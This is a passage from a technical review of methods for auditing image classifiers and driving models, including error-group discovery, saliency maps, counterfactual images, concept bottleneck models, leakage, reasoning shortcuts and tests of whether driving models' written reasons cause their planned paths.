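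Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools can give people a false sense of security. The low recovery rate makes this a real danger. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a detector has a serious error group. If the search finds such groups 36% of the time and never raises a false alarm, an empty result lowers that chance only to 39%.

Newer methods use language models and often reverse Domino's order. *HiBug2* (2025) first generates visual attributes for the images, such as lighting or clothing, then tags each image with them and searches for combinations with many errors. Every group therefore has a readable description from the start, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten attributes with five values each give more than 16,000 groups defined by up to three attributes, most of them with few or no images, so *HiBug2* includes a faster way to enumerate the groups.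 It also predicts error groups not seen in the data, and on these the accuracy of the tested classifiers fell by up to 64.6%. This is the largest drop, so it doesn't indicate how often such predictions are right.

A pedestrian detector's error concerns one object in the image, but the cause may be that object's relation to another, such as a parked van that hides the person's legs. *GH-ESD* (2025), a method with contributors from Apple, addresses this case. A language model proposes hypotheses about what might cause failures, partly from evidence in the images. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, finds the objects that fit each hypothesis, and a statistical test checks whether errors are more common among them. This test makes a wrong hypothesis fairly harmless. A bigger problem is that the language model may not propose some causes at all, and peculiarities of one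 camera or one road may well be among them.

People can also guide the search. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) starts from a few examples that a person has marked as belonging to a group and chooses which others the person should mark. Its experiments use toxic-text classifiers, so any reduction in the number of labels needed may not carry over to road scenes or X-rays.

### An audit of a hip-fracture detector

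When there are few errors, an expert can look at all of them. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) examined a network that looks for fractures at the top of the thigh bone on X-rays from emergency departments. They trained it on 45,786 images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia and tested it on 400 images of other patients, half of them with a fracture. The ground truth came from X-ray reports, surgical records, later scans and at least six months of follow-up. Five radiologists read the same 400 images.

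The main measure was the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen fracture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy hip. The network's AUC was 0.994 and the radiologists' was 0.969. The network found 95.5% of the fractures, missing nine, and cleared 99.5% of the healthy hips, with one false alarm. No doctor in the study matched either rate. The comparison slightly disadvantaged the radiologists, because an answer of "likely fracture, needs further imaging" counted as no fracture. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues counted such answers as fractures, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985.

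Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then looked for the worst mistakes the network could make. They followed the procedure in *The medical algorithmic audit* (2022), which includes testing subgroups and exploring individual errors. They first compared results by sex, age and nine types of fracture that a radiologist had defined in advance, and found nothing alarming. The network did worse than the radiologists on nine subtle fractures (0.964 against 0.982) and at least slightly better in every other subgroup.

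A radiologist then reviewed every error and noticed that hips with abnormal bones appeared disproportionately often. The team went back through the test images and found six such hips, which had either Paget's disease, which disturbs the structure of the bone, or severe joint deformities. The network was wrong on half of them, compared with 2.5% of all images. They made up 1.5% of the test set but accounted for three of the network's ten errors.

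Three errors in six images are weak evidence of the true error rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 88%. The 50% estimate is probably also too high, because the errors drew attention to the group. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues do not claim statistical reliability and say they aim to discover possible sources of failure. A hospital would have to collect new cases to measure the error rate for patients with Paget's disease.

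One missed fracture belonged to no group. The pieces of bone had moved well apart, which makes a fracture easy for a person to see. The subgroup figures gave no hint of this error, since the network's AUC was 1.000 for both moderate and severe displacement. An AUC measures only ranking, so it can be perfect even if a fracture scores below the threshold for an alarm. (The same weakness appeared on a larger scale at a hospital in California, where the AUC held up but the network found only 75% of fractures at its original threshold.)

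Reviewing the errors by hand took little work because there were only ten. If a detector missed 6,000 pedestrians in a large test set, there would be too many errors for one person to review, and automatic grouping would be more useful.

### Heat maps

A group of errors shows where a model fails but not why. The most common tool for finding the reason is a heat map, or saliency map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output.

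Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a method called Grad-CAM. A late layer of an image network contains many small maps, each of which shows where in the image the network responds to some pattern. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for "fracture" would rise if each map *k* became slightly stronger, and uses the result as that map's weight *wₖ*. It then adds up the maps:

heat at a point = sum over all maps *k* of *wₖ* × (strength of map *k* at that point)

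It sets negative values to zero and stretches the result over the original image.

On the hip X-rays, the heat maps often highlighted the inner edge of the neck of the thigh bone, which is part of Shenton's line, a smooth curve that radiologists check for breaks. They rarely highlighted the outer edge, even when the bone was clearly broken there and the network had correctly reported a fracture. In the displaced fracture that the network missed, the pieces formed a plausible unbroken curve. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that the network may have mistaken this curve for an intact hip, but add that little can be determined from a single error.

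A heat map shows where in an image the network responds, but not which feature it responds to. If the map highlights the neck of the bone, the network might be using the bone's curve, its brightness or the sharpness of the image there. Heat maps work better when the cue occupies its own part of the image. For the bear classifier that relied on snow, a heat map that highlighted the background instead of the bear would at least have made someone suspicious.

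### Counterfactual images

Many properties of a skin lesion, such as its colour or the texture of the skin around it, are spread over the whole picture. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues therefore used counterfactual images, which are altered versions of an image that change the classifier's output. They audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two were consumer smartphone apps.

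For each classifier, DeGrave and colleagues trained image generators to produce two versions of a photograph, one that the classifier would classify as benign and one that it would classify as malignant. Both versions had to look realistic and stay close to the original. The researchers changed an earlier technique so that the generators learned to alter only features that affect the classifier's output. Otherwise, a dermatologist might have noticed a difference that had no effect on the output.

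Two dermatologists then examined the pairs independently, in random order and without knowing which version the classifier had labelled malignant. They chose the image more likely to show a melanoma and described in their own words every difference they saw. Their notes on thousands of images showed which attributes tended to push each classifier towards each answer.

All five classifiers relied on how dark the lesion was, and nearly always treated darker lesions as more suspicious, as a dermatologist would. They also used properties of the surrounding skin that dermatologists aren't known to rely on, including hair, texture and a pink tint. Brown spots near the lesion made some classifiers lean towards "malignant" and others towards "benign". In one case, a smartphone app classified a harmless lesion as malignant partly because the skin around it lacked prominent grooves.

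DeGrave and colleagues could test the method on the pink tint, because software can change a photograph's colour without changing anything else. They shifted the colours of 20,260 images and ran the classifiers again. Making the images pinker moved the predictions of one classifier, DeepDerm, towards "benign" and those of the app Scanoma towards "malignant", as the dermatologists' notes had suggested. A different lamp or camera setting could therefore change a diagnosis. The researchers couldn't test most of the other attributes this way, because existing tools can't reliably add or remove features such as a pigment pattern without changing something else.

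Darker surrounding skin pushed the classifiers towards "malignant", most clearly in one trained only on images of light skin. The generated images can't show whether the cause is skin tone or lighting, and DeGrave and colleagues consider both worrying. Dermatologists can describe only the differences that they see and have words for, and DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that people may overlook patterns that matter only to a machine.

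This method takes a lot of expert time. At one minute per pair, each dermatologist would need 50 hours for 3,000 pairs. But it covers a classifier's behaviour over a whole set of images, whereas with heat maps, someone has to read a new one for every image.

### Reading a network's internal numbers as concepts

Vision-language models make it possible to describe a network's behaviour without a person annotating every image. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) applied CLIP to ResNet18, an image classifier that sorted photographs into ten classes such as truck, ship and dog. The classifier was right on 96.7% of 5,000 test images.

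The classifier has two parts. An encoder turns the image into 512 numbers, and a head turns those numbers into a class. CLIP also represents an image as 512 numbers, but they have different meanings. Hu and colleagues translated between the two with a matrix *M* and a vector *d*, which they chose to minimise the average over the training images of:

‖*M* × (classifier's numbers) + *d* − (CLIP's numbers)‖²

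Once the classifier's image embeddings are translated into CLIP's space, they can be compared with CLIP's embeddings of words. The translated embedding of a truck picture, for example, should be closer to "metallic" than to "ears". With 18 concepts, there are 324 such comparisons, counting each concept with itself, and a table of how often each one holds gives a rough profile of what the encoder represents.

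The translation also helps to locate faults. If the classifier mislabels a truck but CLIP identifies it correctly from the translated numbers, the error is probably in the head, whereas if CLIP also gets it wrong, the error is more likely in the encoder. CLIP itself correctly classified 145 of the 163 images that the classifier got wrong, and Hu and colleagues attributed 61 of those 145 errors to the encoder and 84 to the head.

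The method was tested by damaging the network on purpose. When a few neurons throughout the encoder were scrambled, it attributed 4,271 errors to the encoder and 405 to the head. When the head was damaged, it attributed 4,571 errors to the head and 101 to the encoder. But when a single block within the encoder was damaged, it attributed 72% of the errors to the head, so it was unreliable for a more local fault.

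Among misclassified trucks with encoder errors, the comparisons that failed most often involved wheels and text. An engineer could respond by collecting more pictures of trucks with visible wheels or lettering. However, this group contained only eight trucks, so a difference of 0.25 between two profiles, which Hu and colleagues treat as relatively large, amounts to about two images.

They also tried to detect errors during operation by checking whether a new image's profile looked more like those of past errors or past successes. Their introduction gives a detection accuracy of about 80%, but their results table gives an overall figure of 16.3% for ordinary misclassifications. The figures for individual classes range from 50% to 100%, so 16.3% can't be their average. This part of the test included only about 41 errors, so none of these numbers is very informative.

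The method relies on CLIP's judgments throughout, which limits where it can work. CLIP learned to recognize trucks and ears from captions on the web, and it may be much less reliable on hairline fractures or wet roads in infrared. The classifier in this study also never had to use the 18 concepts, unlike models designed to compute their answers from concepts, so a profile that shows "wheels" in the encoder's features doesn't prove that the head uses them.

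### Do explanations help people catch errors?

An explanation is useful in an audit only if someone who sees it can recognise a faulty model. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting artificial cues in training images and confirming that the resulting models relied on them. They then measured whether explanations would reveal a cue to a user who did not know what it was. They tested heat maps and similar methods that score parts of the input, methods that measure the influence of a named concept, and methods that list the training images that most affected an output.

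None of these methods worked well when the cue was unknown, and they did worst on cues that aren't visible objects, such as a blurred background. The methods that score parts of the input also flagged cues in models that did not use them. An auditor who relied on them could reject a sound model and approve a faulty one.

Explanation methods are much more useful when the auditor already suspects a particular error. An auditor who suspects that a network relies on the hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray can select the images with tags and check whether the heatmap highlights that corner. Without that suspicion, the auditor sees a slightly bright corner among many other bright patches, and most of the images may have no tag at all. A blurred background has no distinct patch for a heatmap to highlight, and a concept method can measure the influence of blur only if someone thinks to test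 for it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. It also compares explanations from models with and without a planted cue. This is a sensible way to rank explanation methods in the laboratory, but an auditor seldom has a clean copy of the model for comparison. Even when explanations differ measurably between two models, they can look normal to someone who sees only one model's explanations.

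For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and showed them case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

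The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a study in which each clinician first saw two cases without AI, then six with a model's predictions. Three of the six used a standard model and three used a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, outside the lungs, where pneumonia does not occur.

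Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far the predictions moved that figure, in percentage points.

| | Predictions only | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have helped, made no difference, or done harm. Even a benefit of 7.2 points would leave the clinicians about four points worse off than with no AI.

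These clinicians had a harder task than an auditor. Each saw only three predictions from a biased model, on three different patients, and also had to make diagnoses. An auditor comparing 200 heat maps could plausibly notice that they repeatedly highlight the bones of elderly patients, but Jabbour and colleagues did not test this.

Most other studies are weaker. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rates only eight studies, or 15.7% of those it covers, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first unaided, then with a model's prediction, and then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map, but the second increase was not statistically significant. The fixed order makes even the first gain hard to interpret, because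 a second look at the same scan might help by itself. Like the study by Jabbour and colleagues, this one found little benefit from the heat map, but it didn't test whether surgeons would notice a faulty model.

In another of the eight, researchers randomly assigned 118 people to see counterfactual images or one of two other kinds of explanation. Those who saw counterfactual images reported better understanding, more trust and more satisfaction. The participants were not medical experts, and the increase in trust is ambiguous because, in an audit, a good explanation of a bad model should lower trust.

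### Suspected and unsuspected cues

Checking a suspected cue takes fairly little work. Suppose an auditor suspects that a collapsed-lung detector relies on chest drains. The check only requires someone to record whether a drain is visible in each of 400 X-rays with a collapsed lung. If 200 show a drain, and the detector misses 10 of those and 40 of the other 200, its miss rates are 5% and 20%. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 9 to 21.

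The comparison alone doesn't prove that the drain is the cause, since patients without drains may also have smaller collapses that are harder to see. The auditor can test this by changing only the cue, as DeGrave and colleagues did with colour. Like the comparison, this test doesn't require anyone to interpret a heat map. Software could remove the drain from an image and run the detector again, although a clumsy edit might leave traces that the detector also responds to.

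Someone has to think of a cue before they can plan this kind of test for it. Automatic grouping and counterfactual images can suggest candidate cues, and people with the right training can recognise them. The radiologist who reviewed the hip errors knew what abnormal bone looks like, whereas an engineer might have seen ten unrelated mistakes. But Domino missed almost two-thirds of the groups its developers had planted, and nobody can calculate how many unplanted groups a search has missed.

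A search also can't find a group that is missing from the test data. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues left out all hips with metal implants, and they had no records of race or ethnicity, so they could not compare results between ethnic groups. *The medical algorithmic audit* recommends that hospitals and developers share responsibility for auditing and safety monitoring and set up ways to give each other feedback. A doctor who reports an unusual miss may be the first to see an error group that the test data did not contain.

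## Models built around human-readable concepts

Hu and colleagues found traces of "wheels" in a classifier's internal numbers but could not show that the classifier used them to recognise a truck. To remove this doubt, designers use a concept bottleneck, a model that first predicts concepts chosen by people, such as "head" or "legs", and then computes its answer from those predictions alone. Anyone reviewing an error can read the concept scores for that image, change one and see what the model would have answered.

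### From image to concepts to answer

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to turn almost any image network into such a model. The idea was older, but early versions had lost out to networks that go straight from pixels to answer and were more accurate. The model has two functions. The function *g* takes in the image *x* and outputs a score for each concept. The function *f* takes in only those scores and outputs the answer:

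answer = *f*(*g*(*x*))

Each training image needs a label *y* for the answer and a label *c*ⱼ for every concept *j*. Training adjusts both functions to minimise:

loss = sum over images of [ *L*(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + λ × sum over concepts *j* of *L*(*g*ⱼ(*x*), *c*ⱼ) ]

*L* is a penalty that grows as a prediction moves away from its label, and λ sets how much concept errors count. At λ = 0, the scores are not trained to match the concepts they are named after, and the model is an ordinary network with a narrow layer in the middle.

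Koh and colleagues call this joint training. In sequential training, engineers first fit *g* to the concept labels, then fit *f* to the scores that *g* produces. In independent training, they fit *f* to the human concept labels, so *f* first receives scores from *g* when the model is in use.

Suppose a pedestrian detector has three concepts, each scored from 0 to 1, and *f* adds them up with these (invented) weights:

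*s* = −5.5 + 3 × head + 4 × legs + 2 × upright

The detector reports a pedestrian if *s* is above zero. It misses a man in dark trousers who is standing in front of a dark hedge. His scores are 0.9 for "head", 0.1 for "legs" and 0.9 for "upright", so *s* is −0.6. His legs are visible in the image, so the auditor changes the "legs" score to 1. This raises *s* to 3.0, and the detector reports him. Raising the other two scores to 1 instead would leave *s* at −0.1, so the wrong score for "legs" accounts for the miss. This doesn't explain why *g* scored the legs so low, and the auditor is still guessing that the dark trousers were the cause.

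The auditor can also check *f* without looking at any images. Three concepts, each present or absent, give eight combinations, and *s* is above zero in only three of them, all of which include legs. This detector will therefore miss anyone whose legs are fully hidden behind a parked car, even if every concept score is correct. The auditor can find this fault in a few minutes. With an ordinary network, someone would have to think of the problem and collect images that expose it.

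### Results on knees and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the method on 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts such as wing colour. On the X-rays, the joint model graded arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3 with a typical error of 0.418, slightly lower than an ordinary network's 0.441. It misidentified the species in 19.9% of the bird photographs, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network and 24.0% for an independently trained bottleneck.

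To test corrections, Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist by replacing concept scores with the human labels. Replacing two of the ten scores reduced the typical error from just over 0.4 to about 0.3. On the bird images, a large gain required correcting several groups of concepts. The simulated expert never makes a mistake, and they say more careful studies with people would be needed to show a real benefit.

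In a joint model trained on the X-rays with λ at only 0.01, replacing the concept scores with the correct values made the model's answers slightly worse.

### Incomplete concept lists and newer variants

A list of concepts will rarely contain everything that matters. A wheelchair user with a blanket over their legs has a visible head but no visible legs or upright posture, so the detector above would miss them even if it judged all three concepts correctly.

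*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect by keeping only a random quarter of the bird concepts. A plain bottleneck's accuracy fell from 71.0% to 56.5%, while an ordinary network, which doesn't need the concepts, stayed at about 71%.

Many newer variants therefore let the answer draw on more than the concept scores. A concept embedding model represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score, so the numbers for "legs" can also carry other details of the image. With the same quarter of the concepts, it reached 74.4%. Other variants add a direct path from the image to the answer.

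*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes variants that convert an existing network into a concept bottleneck model and others that model how concepts occur together. Label-free variants get their concept labels from a vision-language model such as CLIP. This saves human work, but Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues note that it introduces CLIP's mistakes into the labels.

### Leakage

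Even a single score can carry more than its name suggests. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) uses a simple task with two concepts, where the right answer is "yes" if either is present. Suppose joint training arrives at these scores for concept 1:

| Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Right answer | Score for concept 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | no | 0.1 |
| absent | present | yes | 0.4 |
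| present | absent or present | yes | 0.9 |

With a cut-off at 0.5, the score correctly shows whether concept 1 is present every time. But *f* can also get every answer right from this score alone, with a cut-off at 0.25. An auditor who looks at the second row will see that concept 1 is absent and concept 2 is present, and will conclude that concept 2 led to the "yes", although *f* did not use it. If the auditor then replaces the 0.4 with the correct value, 0, the answer changes to "no". Something similar may explain why correct values made Koh and colleagues' model worse at λ = 0.01.

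This is leakage. Researchers measure it with mutual information, *I*, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

task leakage = *I*(concept score; right answer) − *I*(true concept; right answer)

If the four combinations of concepts are equally common, the uncertainty about the answer is 0.81 bits. Knowing whether concept 1 is present removes 0.31 bits. Knowing its score removes all 0.81, so the leakage is 0.5 bits, even though the concept accuracy is 100%. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes this leakage about the answer from inter-concept leakage, in which a score contains extra information about another concept. The difference between scores of 0.1 and 0.4 contains such information here.

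*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found early signs of the problem. It applied explanation methods to trained models and found that their concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. Adebayo and colleagues showed that such methods can mislead, so direct measures of leakage are better evidence.

Several measures of leakage appeared in 2025. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) illustrates leakage with a model whose score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, because the name helps it predict "male". The paper trains two simple classifiers to predict the answer, one from the true concepts and one from the model's scores. It measures leakage as the advantage of the second classifier over the first, averaged as concepts are added one at a time. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues propose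 a measure based on information theory in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), but they validated it mainly on synthetic data, where they could control the leakage.

A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four kinds of model, each trained once. A plain bottleneck has a task leakage of 0.052, a concept embedding model 0.098, and an energy-based model 0.002. The energy-based model's score is low because it predicts the answer from the image without using its concepts. An auditor should therefore also check that changing the concepts changes the answer.

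The simplest remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before *f* receives it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an improvised limit on information. In the table, 0.1 and 0.4 both become 0, so *f* has to use concept 2. Rounding also discards uncertainty about the concept, since 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1. A more general approach adds a training penalty for any information in a concept's representation beyond the concept itself. Independent training also helps, because *f* learns from human labels and so can't learn to exploit hidden information in the scores, but it had the higher error rate on the birds, at 24.0%.

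Leakage can sometimes make a model safer. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* points out that some models lose a lot of accuracy if they have to rely on the bottleneck alone. If leakage lets a detector find a wheelchair user it would miss using only its three concepts, closing the leak could lead to deaths. A carmaker could reasonably keep the leaky detector, but it would have to support any claim about the miss rate with ordinary testing and could not present the concept scores as the reasons for the detector's answers.

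### Reasoning shortcuts

A model can also learn an entirely wrong meaning for a concept and still answer correctly. This is a particular risk in neuro-symbolic models, where a network predicts the concepts and written rules turn them into an answer. Engineers usually train these models on answers without concept labels, and rely on the rules to determine what the concepts mean.

Suppose a car follows the rule "if there is a red light or a pedestrian, stop", but its network outputs "red light" for pedestrians and "pedestrian" for red lights. The car still stops every time it should, so training doesn't correct the swap. More images of the same kind won't help, because the rule treats the two concepts identically. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) analyses these reasoning shortcuts and finds them in both synthetic and real-world tasks.

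Confusing pedestrians with red lights becomes dangerous when the traffic rules change. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, built rsbench, a set of tasks that includes one with computer-generated traffic scenes. They trained five kinds of model under ordinary traffic rules and then tested them as an autonomous ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency. An ambulance that had swapped the two concepts would treat a pedestrian as a red light and drive on.

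The table shows F1 scores, which account for both misses and false alarms. A perfect score is 1. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks are the two neuro-symbolic models.

| Model | Actions, ordinary rules | Concepts | Actions, ambulance rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
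| CLIP-based model | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

The ordinary network looks best under the original rules, but its score halves when the rules change. The concept bottleneck received about 700 examples with concept labels and had the best concepts, but its simple *f* was too weak for the task. The two neuro-symbolic models probably give the clearest test, because engineers can replace their written rules directly. Both did worse with the new rules, even though these were correct. The gap can be far larger on other tasks. When DeepProbLog learned to add handwritten digits from a restricted set of sums, it scored 0.94 on the sums and 0.06 on the digits.

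Addition also shows when rules are enough to determine the correct reading of each digit. If a network is trained only on a 2 and a 3 with the label "5", it could just as well read them as 1 and 4. If it reads each digit separately and the training data contain every pair, only the correct reading fits all the labels. Two zeros add up to 0, which determines the reading of zero. A zero and a one add up to 1, which then determines the reading of one, and so on up to nine.

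The rsbench benchmark includes a program that counts, before any training, how many readings of the concepts would give the right answer on every example. If the count is 1, the rules and data fix each concept's meaning. For a rule that requires all three concepts to be present, the count is 6 even with complete data, because there are six ways to assign three names to three concepts and the rule gives the same answer for all six. If the answer instead depends on whether the number of concepts present is odd, the count rises to 24, because the network can also invert any two concepts. With a single training example, it rises to 192. The program relies on assumptions that the benchmark's set of real dashcam images doesn't meet, so it can't yet count the shortcuts there.

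If the count is above 1, engineers can add a task that separates the concepts, such as ambulance driving, or give the network concept labels. According to Bortolotti and colleagues, labelling the concepts is the only general and certain way to avoid shortcuts. A few labels may be enough. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) describes a method that compares each input with labelled examples. With one example per concept, it raised the concept F1 score from 4% to 96% on a digit task and from 25% to 94% on a task with coloured shapes. The theory behind the method assumes that images of the same concept form a cluster in the network's internal numbers. This seems plausible for red lights and pedestrians, which look different from each other, but less so for a concept such as "about to cross".

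An auditor who reviews only wrong answers will miss shortcuts that lead to correct ones, so the auditor also has to check the concepts behind a random sample of correct answers. If a random sample of 300 correct "stop" decisions contains no swapped concepts, then by the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that swaps occur in less than about 1% of such decisions.

### Correcting concepts after conditions change

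Concept corrections should be especially useful on unfamiliar images, for instance when a radiologist can still read a grainy X-ray that the model misreads. But Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that corrections work much less well on these images in many newer variants of these models.

In a concept embedding model, the numbers that *f* receives for a concept are:

*p* × *v*⁺(*x*) + (1 − *p*) × *v*⁻(*x*)

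Here *p* is the estimated probability that the concept is present, and *v*⁺ and *v*⁻ are lists of numbers representing "present" and "absent". A correction sets *p* to 1 or 0, but the model still computes *v*⁺ and *v*⁻ from the image *x*. If the image is noisy, these lists may be unlike anything *f* received in training, and the answer can stay wrong even after an expert has corrected every concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. A plain bottleneck avoids it because a correction replaces the concept's score with a constant, so once an expert has corrected every concept, *f* receives the same input for a noisy image as for a clean one.

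Their own model, MixCEM, splits each list into a fixed part and a part that depends on the image:

*v*(*x*) = fixed part + (1 − *H*) × image-dependent part

*H* measures the uncertainty about the concept, from 0 to 1. When the model is unsure, it mostly ignores the image-dependent part. In tests with random black and white specks, its accuracy after corrections was up to about 48% higher than that of a concept embedding model. The largest gain was on an animal task with only a tenth of the concepts.

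Accuracy is much lower without corrections. On the bird images with a quarter of the concepts, specks in 5% of the pixels reduced MixCEM's accuracy from 74.5% to 29.7% and the concept embedding model's from 74.4% to 24.1%, so an expert would have to intervene on most images. The method also depends on the model's predictions becoming less certain when conditions change. If they are confident but wrong, the misleading part remains. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues add that experts cannot correct a concept if the image is too poor for them to recognise it.

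A bottleneck can reduce errors under some shifts even if nobody corrects its predicted concepts. Koh and colleagues gave each bird species its own type of background in training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test images and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. Several species share a concept such as "black wing", so the bottleneck's training images showed it against many backgrounds, and the model relied less on any one of them. Koh and colleagues warn that an arbitrary set of concepts would not necessarily help. An error rate of 48% is also far too high for any safety use.

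Someone in a clinic may have time to correct a concept, but nobody has time on the road, so corrections there are useful only for analysing errors afterwards.

### Driving models trained end to end

Engineers train some driving systems as a single model, end to end, from sensor data to the path the car should take (its trajectory). These systems have no separate step that outputs "pedestrian, 30 metres ahead", so an auditor has no list of detected pedestrians to compare with the labels and can't calculate a miss rate.

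There are good reasons to train a driving model end to end. Any fixed list of objects leaves something out, and a planner that receives only the list can't recover what is missing. End-to-end training also lets driving errors shape what the model learns to perceive. A model trained on the resulting path is penalized less for confusing a bus with a truck than for confusing a person with the road.

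Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives a developer's case for moving in this direction. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, found that many small modules, each for one job, became impossible to maintain at scale. It now prefers fewer, larger models, which make better use of its data and rely less on people's assumptions about what is relevant. But it rejects a pure end-to-end design as too hard to understand. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, made a similar argument against competitors' systems in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, since a simpler route to self-driving would make its head start less valuable.

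Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that can be trained end to end and whose parts exchange learned numbers that people can't read. As a compromise, the model also outputs objects, their attributes and a map of the road, which Waymo uses for safety checks, simulation and evaluation. An auditor can compare the objects with labels and calculate a miss rate. However, the learned numbers also feed into the path, so the object list isn't a bottleneck. The car might brake for a pedestrian who is missing from the list, or fail to brake for one who is on it.

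A separate validation layer in Waymo's cars checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls this layer independent, but the 2025 post describes one decoder that generates both the paths and the signals for validating them. If the perception component that feeds this decoder misses a pedestrian, the validation layer may miss the pedestrian too. Neither post gives an error rate for the layer.

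In NVIDIA's software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, an end-to-end model does the main driving while a conventional safety system runs in parallel. NVIDIA says this provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. An auditor can test the conventional system in familiar ways, such as measuring how often it misses pedestrians. But its outputs describe only what that system detected, so they can't explain why the end-to-end model chose a path.

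Researchers can also search a trained driving model for human-readable features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) reports that changing individual features altered the planned path predictably. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) tests extracted concepts by suppressing them.

### Written reasons and the path the car takes

Some driving models, called vision-language-action models, write out a reason along with the path, for example that the car should move right because a truck is blocking the left side of the lane. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model trained to keep its reasons consistent with its driving, and reports better results than end-to-end baselines, especially in difficult scenes with several road users.

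Researchers can test whether a driving model's written reason causes the path it plans by removing or changing the reason and seeing whether the path changes. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports that removing the reasoning made little difference to planning scores, while removing information about the car's own state and its navigation lowered them sharply. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), planning got slightly better without the reasoning for three models, including Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, and slightly worse for a fourth.

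In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning with reasons for contradictory actions, and the model's path did not change. They tried this on only one scene, so this shows that a path can be independent of the stated reason, but not how often this happens.

The main experiment covered 13 models and 7,285 questions, such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. Across models, the share of correct answers had almost no correlation with the error in the planned path (−0.1). Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, less than the 45.8% expected from guessing, but had the fourth-lowest path error. Answers in the wrong format counted as wrong, which may explain part of the low score. With 13 models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate link is still possible. Comparing models also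 can't show whether a given model's reasoning affects its path.

Experiments that alter a model's input give mixed results on whether its stated reason and its path change together. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) shows a selected failure in which Alpamayo 1.5 gives a stopped truck as its reason for moving right. After the image is edited, it gives a vehicle entering from the right as its reason for moving left, but the path stays about the same. By contrast, *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites an experiment by Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who disturbed the sensor data of Alpamayo-R1 and found that the path deviated 5.3 times as much when the stated reason changed as when it did not.

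These findings are compatible, because a disturbance that makes a truck unrecognisable can change both the written reason and the path without the reason causing the path. A sudden change in the reason could therefore still be a useful warning sign. But if a car passes too close to a cyclist and the written reason mentions only a parked van, engineers can't conclude that the model overlooked the cyclist. To use a written reason in a safety case, engineers need to test it as they would a suspected cue, by changing it and measuring whether the path changes too.

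### The human work that remains

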